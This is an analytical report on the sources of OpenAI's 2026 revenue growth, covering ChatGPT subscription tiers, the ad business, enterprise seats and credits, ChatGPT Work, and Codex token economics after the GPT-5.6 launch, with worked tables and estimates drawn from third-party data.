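Pro subscribers also add to revenue, since each pays $200, as much as ten people paying $20. For Pro alone to lift the average from $20 to $24, about 1.1 million of the 50 million subscribers, or 2.2%, would have to be on it. OpenAI's forecast implies fewer than that. It had Pro doubling by the end of 2026 but remaining below 1% of 122 million subscribers, which implies at most about 600,000 Pro subscribers before that growth.

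The two explanations are compatible. If 44 million people were on Plus, 3 million on Go at $5, and 600,000 on Pro at $200, they would pay $1.015 billion a month, an average of $21.30 each. Another 9 million Plus subscribers would bring monthly revenue to nearly $1.2 billion and total subscribers to between 56 million and 57 million. If the new subscribers had mostly chosen Go instead, OpenAI would have needed over 20 million of them, and it would surely have announced a total of 70 million. So up to March, most of the new revenue probably came from Plus or Pro, despite Go's worldwide launch.

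Other consumer income could account for part of the gap. Advertising was too small to explain it at this point. OpenAI put it at a little over $100 million a year at the end of March, or about 17 cents a month per subscriber. Credits could be worth more, but OpenAI has not published a figure for them. The consumer 60% in this calculation may also include revenue that OpenAI does not count as enterprise but that is unrelated to ChatGPT subscriptions, such as API sales to individual developers.

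Finally, the $24 is an upper limit for 50 million subscribers, because OpenAI said enterprise was "more than 40%" of revenue. If it was 45%, consumers were paying $1.1 billion a month, or $22 each. Some combination of these small corrections is enough to resolve the puzzle without any large hidden source of income.

### What would add $5 billion to $9 billion

OpenAI wrote in its newsletter that enterprise brought in over half of its revenue by August. That leaves a bit under $20 billion of a $40 billion run rate for consumers. Consumers probably accounted for $5 billion to $9 billion of the growth since December. About $1 billion of this came from advertising, so subscriptions and credits probably added the other $4 billion to $8 billion.

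The table shows how much different combinations of subscribers and average price would have added to the consumer run rate by August. It assumes a starting run rate of $12.5 billion at the end of 2025, or about 47.5 million subscribers paying an average of $22 a month, including credits. All the figures are calculations, not reported numbers.

| Subscribers in August | Average of $18 | Average of $20 | Average of $22 | Average of $24 |
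|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | −$1.7 billion | −$0.5 billion | +$0.7 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| 60 million | +$0.5 billion | +$1.9 billion | +$3.3 billion | +$4.8 billion |
| 70 million | +$2.6 billion | +$4.3 billion | +$6.0 billion | +$7.7 billion |
| 80 million | +$4.8 billion | +$6.7 billion | +$8.6 billion | +$10.5 billion |

None of these prices comes close to $4 billion with 50 million subscribers, but any average from $20 to $24 does with 70 million, the middle of the estimated range for August. The average price could hardly have been much lower. If 70 million people had paid $9 on average, the top of OpenAI's forecast range for the end of the year, consumer subscription revenue would have fallen by about $5 billion instead of growing.

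Go cannot have produced most of the increase. A new Go subscriber at the American price adds $96 to the annual run rate, so adding $4 billion would take about 42 million of them, which would nearly have doubled the number of subscribers in eight months. Adding the same amount would take 17 million new Plus subscribers, or 4.2 million people moving from Plus to the $100 version of Pro.

A mixture is more plausible. Suppose that 12 million people joined Plus, 8 million joined Go at an average of $6 a month, and 2 million moved from Plus to Pro at $100. The new Plus subscribers would add $2.9 billion to the run rate, the Go subscribers $0.6 billion and the upgrades $1.9 billion. The total would be $5.4 billion, with 67.5 million subscribers and an unchanged average price of $22. The upgrades would add more than three times as much revenue as the Go subscriptions without changing the subscriber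 count.

张 is less hopeful, arguing that the $20 plan holds the average price down, so consumer revenue can grow only by adding more Plus subscribers. 虎嗅网 similarly argued in December that Plus subscribers may use ChatGPT more and more, but unless they upgrade, OpenAI earns no more from them and has to pay for more computing. Both are largely right about the monthly fee, but they underrate credits and the $100 plan, which let OpenAI charge its heaviest users more. If ChatGPT had 64 million subscribers in August, near the bottom of the estimated range, the average price must have been at least $21.50 to add $4 billion, and nearly $27 to add $8 billion. Without published figures for Pro subscribers or credit sales, it is hard to say how much of the growth came from these users.

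### Who sees ads, and how OpenAI sells them

OpenAI announced its plan for ads the day it launched Go worldwide. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote that the ads would appear at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for free users and Go subscribers in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its chatbot, Gemini.

OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation, so someone planning a renovation might see an ad for flooring below the answer. Depending on the country and the user's settings, OpenAI may also draw on other information from that person's use of ChatGPT, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company labels the ads, says they do not influence the answers, and does not give advertisers access to people's conversations. Sacra reports that it also keeps ads away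 from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18.

The first ads ran in February as a small trial. OpenAI sold them through its own sales staff and agencies, and initially required each advertiser to commit at least $200,000, according to Sacra. The trial passed $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* reported in March that OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers by that point, which works out to about $167,000 each in annualized spending. OpenAI had just hired David Dugan, a former Meta advertising executive, to run the ad business, and was preparing to extend the trial to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

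In May, OpenAI opened Ads Manager, a service it had planned for April that lets advertisers buy ads themselves. There is no longer a minimum spend, and a small shop can set up a campaign without talking to a salesperson. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for each click or let OpenAI's system spend their budget where it predicts the most sales or sign-ups. To measure those results, advertisers can add OpenAI code to their websites that records what people do there after clicking an ad.

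By August, OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers, and it said small and medium-sized businesses made up a "material share" of its ad business. The average advertiser was spending much less than in March, at most $50,000 a year if there were at least 20,000 of them. OpenAI was selling ads in over 40 countries, and on August 31 it opened Ads Manager to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. EconoTimes puts the August number at 89 countries, perhaps because it includes those where self-service was only just launching.

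### How much the ads bring in

OpenAI announced on August 31 that advertising had reached an annualized $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. All of this revenue counts as growth because advertising launched after late 2025. It makes up 5% of a $20 billion increase in the run rate, or 5.4% of an $18.6 billion increase if The Information's $21.4 billion is the starting point.

The share was probably a little smaller when Bloomberg published its report in mid-August. Ad revenue grew from $100 million in late March to $1 billion in late August, an average of nearly 60% a month. At that pace, it would have been around $800 million in mid-August, or 4% of a $20 billion increase. Bloomberg named advertising as one of the causes of growth, but it can only have been a minor one.

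Ads also brought in very little per person. ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users, the great majority of whom were not paying for Plus or Pro, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue came to about a dollar per user. The average was higher among people who saw ads, since many users lived in countries where OpenAI was not yet selling them. But an American who moves from Plus to Go pays $144 a year less, and ads would have to earn that much from that one person to make up the difference. If 35 million people had moved down, as OpenAI forecast, they would have paid $5 billion a year less at US prices, five times what the whole ad business was bringing in. Many of them seem to have stayed on Plus, which probably helped OpenAI's revenue.

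In April, OpenAI expected to make $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, as The Daily Upside pointed out after the August announcement. ChatGPT's ads only reached an annualized pace of $1 billion at the end of August, and even a full year at that pace would have fallen $1.5 billion short of the forecast.

Ad sales have kept growing since, but the annualized $3 billion that Friar reported in early December, up from $2 billion before the holidays, is extrapolated from one day's ad revenue, according to 虎嗅网. That day was Cyber Monday, November 30, one of the biggest days of the year for online shopping in the United States, when companies spend heavily on advertising. A rate of $3 billion a year is about $8.2 million a day, compared with $5.5 million at the earlier pace. The higher figure shows only that OpenAI took in about $2.7 million more than usual that day.

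Even taken at face value, $3 billion would be only about 6% of OpenAI's total run rate of $50 billion. If ads had continued at that pace for all of December, their revenue for the year would be around $800 million, assuming steady growth between the reported figures, or about a third of what OpenAI expected in April. Sacra, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with two advertising companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to help fill unused ad space in ChatGPT.

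## Business and enterprise plans

Companies supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue by August 2026. Some of that money came from the API, and much of the rest came from ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans.

### Seats, contracts and credits

In mid-August a Business seat cost $25 a month, or $20 a month with annual billing. OpenAI had cut the annual-billing price from $25 on April 2 (*Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026), during the months in which its revenue doubled.

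A company can add seats at any time and pays immediately for the rest of the billing period. It can drop them only at the next renewal, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. On an annual plan, the renewal may be most of a year away.

Employees who use up the allowance on a Business seat can continue only if their company has bought credits. In an August promotion, OpenAI valued 2,500 credits at $100, which implies a price of 4 cents each.

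Some Enterprise customers buy a pool of credits as part of their contract, and all their employees share it. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, which describes the rules in late 2026, there is no limit per employee unless the company sets one. When the pool runs out, employees can keep using the service by default, and OpenAI may bill the company for the extra usage. An Enterprise customer's spending can therefore rise without anyone there placing an order. Other Enterprise customers pay for tokens in dollars instead of credits.

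OpenAI changed these plans often in 2026. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Could it affect the mid-August run rate? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Annual price of a Business seat drops to $20; Codex-only seats go on sale | Yes |
| April 23 | Token-based Codex pricing reaches existing Enterprise customers who pay in credits | Yes |
| June 24 | OpenAI stops offering new Codex-only seats on Business plans | Yes, slightly |
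| July 9 | ChatGPT Work launches | Yes, for about five weeks |
| End of July | Credits go further on two GPT-5.6 models | Yes, for about two weeks |
| August 24 | New Business subscriptions can have at most 200 seats | No |
| August 25 | Premium seats become generally available | No |

OpenAI announced Premium seats on August 10, three days before Bloomberg's report, in *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026). Apart from a few customers with early access, companies could not buy them until August 25. Premium seats include five times as much usage as the older seats, now called Standard, at five times the price.

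### What a 100-person company pays

Suppose a company buys Standard seats on the annual plan for its 100 employees. At OpenAI's prices, it pays $2,000 a month. Five of its programmers then use up their allowances by giving Codex long jobs, so the company buys each of them, say, $600 of credits a month.

| Situation | Seats per month | Credits per month | Run rate for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats only | $2,000 | None | $24,000 |
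| Five programmers use $600 of credits each | $2,000 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| They use a third as much | $2,000 | $1,000 | $36,000 |
| They get Premium seats and need no credits | $2,400 | None | $28,800 |

The credits increase OpenAI's revenue from this company by 150% without adding any seats. To get the same increase from Standard seats, OpenAI would have to sell the company 150 more, but the company has no additional employees to use them.

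This revenue can also disappear quickly, because the company has to pay for its seats until the annual renewal but can stop buying credits at any time. Its programmers might finish a big project, go on holiday or switch to a rival's coding tool. In the third row, OpenAI loses 40% of its revenue from the company even though every employee still has a seat.

Lower prices also reduce OpenAI's revenue unless customers use more. 张 reports that at the end of July OpenAI cut API and credit prices by 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra and by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the five programmers did all their work on Luna, the same work would now cost $600 a month instead of $3,000. They would have to do five times as much to keep OpenAI's revenue from them unchanged.

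Premium seats can also reduce revenue. On the annual plan, a Premium seat costs $80 a month more than a Standard seat, so OpenAI gains from an upgrade only if the employee was buying less than $80 of credits a month. In the fourth row, the company's bill drops by more than half, on the assumption that the larger allowance covers all of the programmers' work. The heaviest users might still need credits on a Premium seat.

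The run rate also depends on whether OpenAI counts credits when they are sold or when they are used. Credits are valid for a year on most Business plans, so a company that uses $3,000 of credits a month could buy a year's supply for $36,000 in July. If OpenAI annualized July's credit sales, the purchase would add $432,000 to the run rate. If it annualized the credits used in July, the purchase would add $36,000. According to Landymore, OpenAI projects from usage, which would avoid the overstatement.

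### How many businesses and employees pay

OpenAI counts seats on some occasions and businesses on others.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 1 million businesses | Organizations paying for ChatGPT or the API |
| December 2025 | More than 7 million seats | ChatGPT workplace plans |
| February 2026 | More than 9 million paying users | ChatGPT for business |
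| April 2, 2026 | More than 9 million paying users | ChatGPT for business |
| July 31, 2026 | 2 million businesses | Probably the same as in November |

The December figure is from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), and the July figure is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). There seems to be no separate count of business seats after the spring.

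Seats alone cannot account for OpenAI's enterprise revenue, which was at least $800 million in March. A Business seat on the annual plan cost $25 a month, so 9 million users at that price would bring in $225 million, a little over a quarter of the total. Enterprise seats may well cost more, but OpenAI doesn't publish their price. The API and credits must make up much of the other $575 million.

New seats probably added only modestly to revenue by August. OpenAI gained about 2 million seats between December and late February. At that pace, it would have had roughly 13 million by mid-August, 6 million more than in December. At $20 to $25 a month each, the additional seats would add $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion to the run rate, less than a tenth of the total increase. The actual number of seats could be higher if ChatGPT Work brought in many office workers over the summer, or lower, since OpenAI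 was still quoting 9 million in April.

The doubling in the number of businesses is an even weaker indicator of revenue. A company can now open a Business workspace with one seat, and it counts as one customer, just like a bank with thousands of seats. A million new customers with two Standard seats each would add $600 million a year at the monthly price.

Large contracts could add much more, but their terms are not public. In April, Dresser named Goldman Sachs and State Farm among the new customers, and DoorDash and Thermo Fisher among those buying more. She gave no prices, seat numbers or contract lengths.

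### More use by existing customers

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of ChatGPT Enterprise customers through March 2026. The number of tokens the models generated for these customers grew about sevenfold from June 2025. It grew nearly fourfold among companies that had joined by June 2025, so those companies accounted for about half of the total growth.

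The research covers only Enterprise workspaces, not the Business plan or the API. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors, but the study includes a result unfavorable to the company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, points out that total usage was almost flat from October to December 2025, when Anthropic's coding tool was spreading through companies. Usage then grew steeply again in January.

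Growth sped up at the same time for companies that had joined at different times, so Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers in general, rather than each company slowly getting used to ChatGPT. An improved product could explain this, though the study doesn't test that.

Usage also became more concentrated. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the top 10% of enterprise customers, ranked by tokens per active user, with those in the middle. The top group generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in June, by which time Codex was producing most of the tokens.

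Higher usage doesn't directly raise revenue, because OpenAI earns nothing extra when employees use more of an allowance their company has already paid for. That may be why usage soared in early 2026 while the run rate rose by only about a sixth in the first quarter. Revenue should follow usage more closely as more of the heaviest-using customers exceed their allowances or credit pools.

### ChatGPT Work

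On July 9, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses the same technology as Codex (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). If a user asks why a department overspent last month, for example, the agent can collect the figures from the company's connected apps, compare them with the budget, and produce a spreadsheet and slides. It can spend hours on one job or repeat a job every week.

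Enterprise customers could use it on the web from the first day, and Business customers were to get it within days. OpenAI already had something similar for teams. In April, its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* had announced shared agents that a team can set up once for tasks such as preparing a regular report.

ChatGPT Work has no separate price. It draws on the plan's allowance, as Codex does, and longer jobs use more. It can therefore increase revenue if office staff start needing credits as programmers do, or if companies buy seats for people who had no use for a chatbot. Enterprise administrators can limit spending by group and by individual, and employees who need more credits can request them by describing the project and the reason.

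OpenAI said the agent had saved its own staff a lot of time, cutting the finance team's month-end work from days to hours and letting a salesperson prepare a trial product for a customer within 24 hours instead of weeks. Both examples come from the company selling the agent, and neither shows how much customers were spending.

PYMNTS reports a sharp rise in demand for OpenAI's agents, including Codex and ChatGPT Work. By mid-August, the company's coding and work products had 20 million weekly users, according to Sacra. Many of those users may have paid nothing, because the desktop app offers both agents on the free plan.

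OpenAI has not published revenue for ChatGPT Work, and it would be hard to isolate from outside because GPT-5.6 and a new desktop app containing Codex came out on the same day. Enterprise run rate rose 32% that month, according to the memo cited by Asia Business Daily, but all three launches could have contributed.

### The sales organization

Denise Dresser joined OpenAI as chief revenue officer in December 2025 from Salesforce, where she had run the messaging company Slack. On August 13, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, would replace her.

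*Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Rajic started in the week of August 24, so he did not contribute to the $40 billion. Any credit due to the sales leadership belongs to Dresser, who ran a commercial organization of about 1,200 people, and to Brockman, who took charge of revenue in early July. A former employee told Forlini that Dresser had pushed for reliable, detailed sales reporting, and another source said she was constantly traveling to meet prospective customers.

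OpenAI replaced its revenue chief, Dresser, just as enterprise sales were accelerating, which is odd. OpenAI praised her and said she was leaving for other opportunities, but a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called that summer's executive departures an overdue clearing out of underperformers. Brockman wanted OpenAI to overtake Anthropic among businesses, and even fast growth could fall short of that goal. OpenAI also hired a recruiting firm to help build up the sales team. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* takes this as a sign that OpenAI was unhappy with its existing team.

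July's growth may have had little to do with either management. Large companies usually take months to negotiate a contract, so deals that closed in July probably began under Dresser. Existing customers can also increase their usage without a salesperson.

OpenAI also places engineers inside customers' businesses. 张 reports that during 2026 OpenAI set up a joint venture called DeployCo and bought Tomoro, whose engineers work on site with customers. Consulting firms, including McKinsey and Accenture, do similar work as partners. An engineer might connect an agent to a bank's records and set rules for what it may change. The bank's staff can then give the agent work, which uses credits. 张 gives no dates or revenue for either venture, so it isn't clear that they contributed anything by August.

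### What companies' spending shows

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes the best independent evidence on business adoption. Its index covers more than 50,000 US businesses, according to VentureBeat (2026). Ramp counts a business as an OpenAI customer if it pays for a subscription or tokens.

In July, 39.7% of the businesses that use Ramp paid OpenAI, up just 0.23 percentage points from June, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, while 43.5% paid Anthropic, up 1.1 points. OpenAI's total revenue run rate grew by more than 20% that month. If Ramp's customers are at all typical, very little of that growth came from new American business customers. Existing business customers must have spent more, unless most of the growth came from consumers, from abroad or from large corporations that don't use Ramp.

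The index is less useful for tracking the whole period since 2025. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put OpenAI's adoption at 35.8% in October 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported a drop to 32.3% in April. To reach July's figure, OpenAI would have had to gain about 3.6 points in both May and June, yet Ramp described its adoption as slowing in recent months. Ramp may have revised its method, so the spring and summer figures may not be comparable. The earlier figures still show OpenAI's adoption falling between October and April, while its worldwide revenue was growing.

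Ramp also tracks how much companies spend on AI from all suppliers. In July, the median company spent $11.95 per employee per month. The median among the top 10% was $650, and among the top 1% it was nearly $8,000 after a later revision, more than 650 times the overall median. The invented 100-person company, at $50 per employee with credits, would spend about four times the overall median but far less than the median company in the top 10%.

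OpenAI's enterprise revenue therefore probably depends on a small number of very heavy users. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributes the vast majority of AI companies' enterprise revenue to the top 1%. That group's spending fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, warns that the figure is volatile because the group is small, and that many engineers take holidays in August.

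Cheaper AI may also have contributed. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% from its peak in March, to $0.68 around September. At that price, customers have to use about 70% more tokens to spend as much as they did at the peak. Kharazian also heard from companies that were steering staff toward cheaper models by default.

The August dip does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since its run rate reached about $50 billion by the end of September. But Ramp has also seen AI spending fall around November and December, so holidays may partly explain why OpenAI's run rate stalled that autumn.

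## Codex and the models released in July 2026

A programmer using Codex can run up a much larger AI bill than an office worker asking ChatGPT questions, because Codex runs the model repeatedly until the job is finished. ChatGPT usually runs it only once to answer a simple question.

### Why a coding task uses so many tokens

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and a programmer asks Codex to fix it. The job might go like this:

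1. Codex sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of the shop's files. The model replies with the name of a file to open.
2. Codex opens the file and sends the model its contents. They may go through several files before finding the fault.
3. The model writes a plan and a correction, and Codex edits the file.
4. Codex runs the shop's tests and sends the model the results. If a test fails, the model writes another correction and Codex tests again.

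The model stores nothing between these calls, so Codex has to send the whole record of the job each time, including files it opened much earlier. The input therefore gets longer with every step.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to all customers on July 9. Tuck School of Business' *Tuck AI Brief* (2026) lists launch prices per million tokens of $5 for input and $30 for output on Sol, the strongest version; $2.50 and $15 on Terra; and $1 and $6 on Luna.

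The next table shows what some example tasks would cost on Sol, using assumed token counts. A simple question takes 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The coding task starts with 10,000 tokens of input, and each step adds 4,000 to the record, of which the model writes 1,000. OpenAI discounts input it has recently processed. According to Sacra, repeated input on a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost 5% of the normal price in October. The last column assumes that the same discount applied in July.

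| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Full price | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple question | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.035 | $0.035 |
| Coding task, 20 steps | 960,000 | 20,000 | $5.40 | $1.25 |
| Coding task, 40 steps | 3,520,000 | 40,000 | $18.80 | $2.87 |

Even with the discount, the 20-step task costs about 36 times as much as the question. At full price, doubling the number of steps more than triples the cost, because later steps have longer inputs. The 20-step task would cost $1.08 on Luna at full price, a fifth of what it costs on Sol.

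Real jobs can be much larger. *OpenAI Just Declared War on Claude Code* (Haque, 2026) describes a project that used 7 million Codex tokens to build a racing game. At Sol's prices, introduced five months later, those tokens would cost between $35 (if all were input) and $210 (if all were output), before any discount. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) notes that people also run several jobs at once. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" setting that puts four or more agents on a hard problem.

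Customers can't easily predict what this will cost. The programmer in the example doesn't know in advance how many corrections the code will need before it passes the tests. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) warns that unpredictable bills could push Codex users toward open-source alternatives.

### How Codex use becomes revenue

Only customers who pay by the token would be billed the costs in that table. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month whether Codex does one job or ten. But sixteen of the 20-step tasks would use $20 worth of tokens even at the discounted price, which is why OpenAI limits how much Codex work each plan includes. Those limits give heavy users a reason to spend more.

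OpenAI can earn money from Codex in four ways. The amounts below are illustrations based on its prices, and the last one uses the assumed cost of $1.25 per task.

| Source of the money | Example | Added run rate |
|---|---|---|
| New consumer subscription | A free user reaches the Codex limit and buys Plus | $240 |
| Upgrade | A Plus subscriber moves to Pro at $200 a month | $2,160 |
| Business seats and credits | A company buys a Standard seat at $20 a month and $100 of credits a month for the employee | $1,440 |
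| API charges | A software firm builds Codex into its own product and runs 1,000 tasks a month | $15,000 |

Nobody can add these up into an exact Codex total, because a subscription or a seat also pays for everything else in ChatGPT. A programmer might pay $100 a month for Pro, use 90% of their tokens on Codex, and go back to the $20 Plus plan if Codex disappeared. Dividing the fee by tokens attributes $90 a month to Codex, while counting only what OpenAI would lose without Codex attributes $80. The proportional difference can be much larger for an employee who tries Codex once or twice on a seat the company bought for chat, because the first method attributes a small share of the fee to Codex and the second attributes nothing.

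Credits and API charges are easier to trace to particular work, but credits also pay for ChatGPT Work, and some API customers have coding products of their own. One is Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI agent. In April, OpenAI named it among existing customers that were doing more business with OpenAI. Cursor's payments are coding revenue from outside Codex. Bloomberg attributed part of OpenAI's growth to the company's "coding software", which presumably means Codex, but Bloomberg's sources may also have counted some API sales to companies like Cursor.

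There seems to be no published revenue figure for Codex. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks AI coding tools, notes that OpenAI doesn't report Codex revenue separately from ChatGPT, Business, Enterprise or API use. The $5.7 billion in PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* is the whole company's revenue for the first quarter. Haque reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's rival coding agent, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months. Anthropic also sells Claude Code as part of broader subscriptions, so whoever calculated that figure must have chosen some way to divide the fees.

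### Codex users in 2026

Codex began in April 2025 as a command-line tool, and OpenAI treated it as a research project at first, according to 虎嗅网. Many developers thought Anthropic's models were better at large programming projects. OpenAI publishes user numbers, and at the start of 2026 Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users.

OpenAI then made Codex easier to use and useful for more kinds of work. In February it launched a stronger coding model and a desktop app that lets programmers manage several agents at once. An April update let Codex operate other programs on a user's computer. By June 2, OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when the app came out. About a fifth of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

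The July figures come from posts by OpenAI executives. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* cites Tibo Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, for the user counts from 6 million to 8 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports the next milestone, 10 million, and Sacra gives the figure for August.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted | Source |
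|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 600,000 | Codex | 虎嗅网 |
| February | Under 1 million | Codex | Sottiaux, cited by 董 |
| April 8 | 3 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| June 2 | More than 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| July 12 | 6 million | Codex | Sottiaux, cited by 董 |
| About July 13 | 7 million | Probably Codex | Sottiaux, cited by 董 |
| Mid-July | 8 million | Unclear | Sottiaux, cited by 董 |
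| July 21 | More than 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| Mid-August | 20 million | Coding and work products | Sacra |

The user count expanded to include ChatGPT Work in mid-July. The Next Web treats the 8 million as Codex users, while 董 calls them Codex users in the headline and users of Codex and ChatGPT Work in the summary. From July 21, the count clearly covers both products. The rise from about 6 million Codex users shortly after GPT-5.6 came out to 20 million therefore doesn't mean that Codex's own users more than tripled, because many of the additional users may have used only ChatGPT Work.

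OpenAI also moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app on July 9. People who already had the app could then try Codex without installing anything, so some of the new users may have been curious ChatGPT users rather than programmers looking for a better tool.

Codex use has grown fastest outside engineering. In August, OpenAI reported that the number of weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers had grown 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering since February. The large multiples probably reflect very small starting numbers. If a company had 1,000 engineers and ten lawyers using Codex in February, growth at those rates would add 4,000 engineers and 1,070 lawyers.

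User counts are a poor guide to revenue because nobody has published the share of users on paid plans. If the run rate was near $30 billion at the end of June, it grew by about $10 billion by mid-August. To account for all of that growth, each of the 20 million agent users would have to pay about $42 a month more than before. That is more than twice the price of Plus, and it can't be the typical increase, because many users are on free plans.

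A small group of heavy users could still have added a lot of revenue. If 1 million of the 20 million users each brought in another $300 a month through upgrades, credits or API charges, OpenAI's annual run rate would rise by $3.6 billion.

### Whether Codex and GPT-5.6 caused the July acceleration

The timing suggests that the new models contributed to the growth. OpenAI's sales grew 18% in the whole second quarter, and its run rate grew more than 20% in July alone. On July 14, five days after GPT-5.6 was released, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that use of its agents had risen 2.5 times over the past week. 董 reports that traffic in the first 48 hours was about double the previous peak.

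At the July 29 staff meeting, Friar and OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, also credited the growth to GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to Quartz (2026), which relies on CNBC's account of the transcript. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources credited coding software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a Financial Times report that the launch of GPT-5.6 had been "jolting the company's performance after a sluggish start to the year".

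These accounts may not be independent. Bloomberg and the Financial Times cite unnamed people who know OpenAI's finances and could easily have heard the explanation from Friar or her colleagues. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock listing in June, so its executives had good reason to credit growth to new products. Investors will pay more for a company if they think its growth comes from products that are winning customers rather than from one lucky month. Friar and Taylor were speaking privately to staff, which makes a sales pitch a little less likely, but executives at such a closely watched company would expect their remarks to leak.

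The best outside evidence is an August 20 post by Ramp's economist, Kharazian, which KOCPC reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI's enterprise growth so far in the third quarter had overtaken Anthropic's, "82 vs. 76" (presumably percentages), and credited the strength of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Kharazian's figures, which don't rely on OpenAI's own reporting, show that business spending on OpenAI accelerated. His explanation is less certain, since billing data can show which models companies pay for but not why they chose them. The 82% growth rate also can't be applied to OpenAI as a whole. Sacra puts growth in OpenAI's enterprise run rate at 50% for the quarter up to mid-August. The rates may differ because Ramp's customers are unusual or because the two sources calculate growth differently.

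Ramp's later update on August spending suggests a smaller role for Sol. It reported that fairly cheap models such as GPT-5.6 Terra were driving the increase in tokens. The share of tokens from OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models peaked at 53% in August and had since fallen to 45%. Offering a good cheaper model may have helped OpenAI as much as offering a better expensive one.

GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work and the new desktop app launched on the same day, which also makes their effects hard to separate. A finance department might start buying credits in July because ChatGPT Work can prepare its monthly reports, but ChatGPT Work runs on GPT-5.6 and might not have been good enough with an older model. Friar similarly wrote in her essay that every research advance improves ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex and the applications that developers build on the API.

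OpenAI was also giving away some of the extra usage. Sottiaux reset everyone's usage limits to celebrate 8 million users and kept the five-hour usage limit suspended. OpenAI had also found a way to give each subscriber about 10% more capacity. These measures encouraged people to try the new models, but subscribers who would otherwise have reached their limits had less reason to buy credits or upgrade that week. Subscriber revenue therefore probably grew by much less than the 2.5-fold increase in agent use. The cuts to some GPT-5.6 prices came at the end of July, so they could have had little effect on July revenue, but they may have affected August's.

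GPT-5.6 was on general sale for only 23 of July's 31 days. If OpenAI calculates its run rate from a full month's revenue, and sales were flat until the launch, sales would have had to jump by about 27% on July 9 to lift the whole month by 20%. A run rate based on the last week of July would need a rise of only 20% by then, which is more plausible for a single launch. Growth may also have begun to pick up in late June or early July.

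Codex's weekly users increased from about 600,000 to more than 5 million in the first five months of the year, and PYMNTS listed Codex among the causes of growth in the first quarter. But OpenAI's total revenue grew only moderately during those months, so Codex alone doesn't explain why revenue growth sped up in July. Codex may still have been too small in the spring for its rapid growth to show in the total, or its new users may have mostly stayed within their allowances.

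The launch of GPT-5.6 is the best-supported explanation for the acceleration, since Ramp's economist and people at OpenAI both cite it. Codex and the API were probably two of the main ways the new models brought in money. It is unclear how much ChatGPT Work contributed.

### Customers leaving Claude Code

Taylor told the staff meeting that OpenAI had been catching up with Anthropic in coding. Taylor said some people had gone "deep on Claude Code", then "ended up with a very high bill, and started looking for an alternative". Taylor gave no number of customers or amount of money in the part of the transcript that CNBC saw.

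Such a switch would be easy. In May, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* judged that Codex did the same tasks more cheaply and that moving between the two companies' models cost almost nothing. A programmer can point a different agent at the same files without changing the code.

Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, accounted for only 8% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic models in July, while the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%, according to figures Willison reproduces. Willison thinks Fable's cost made it less popular. But these customers were saving money by choosing another Anthropic model, which is simpler than moving to OpenAI.

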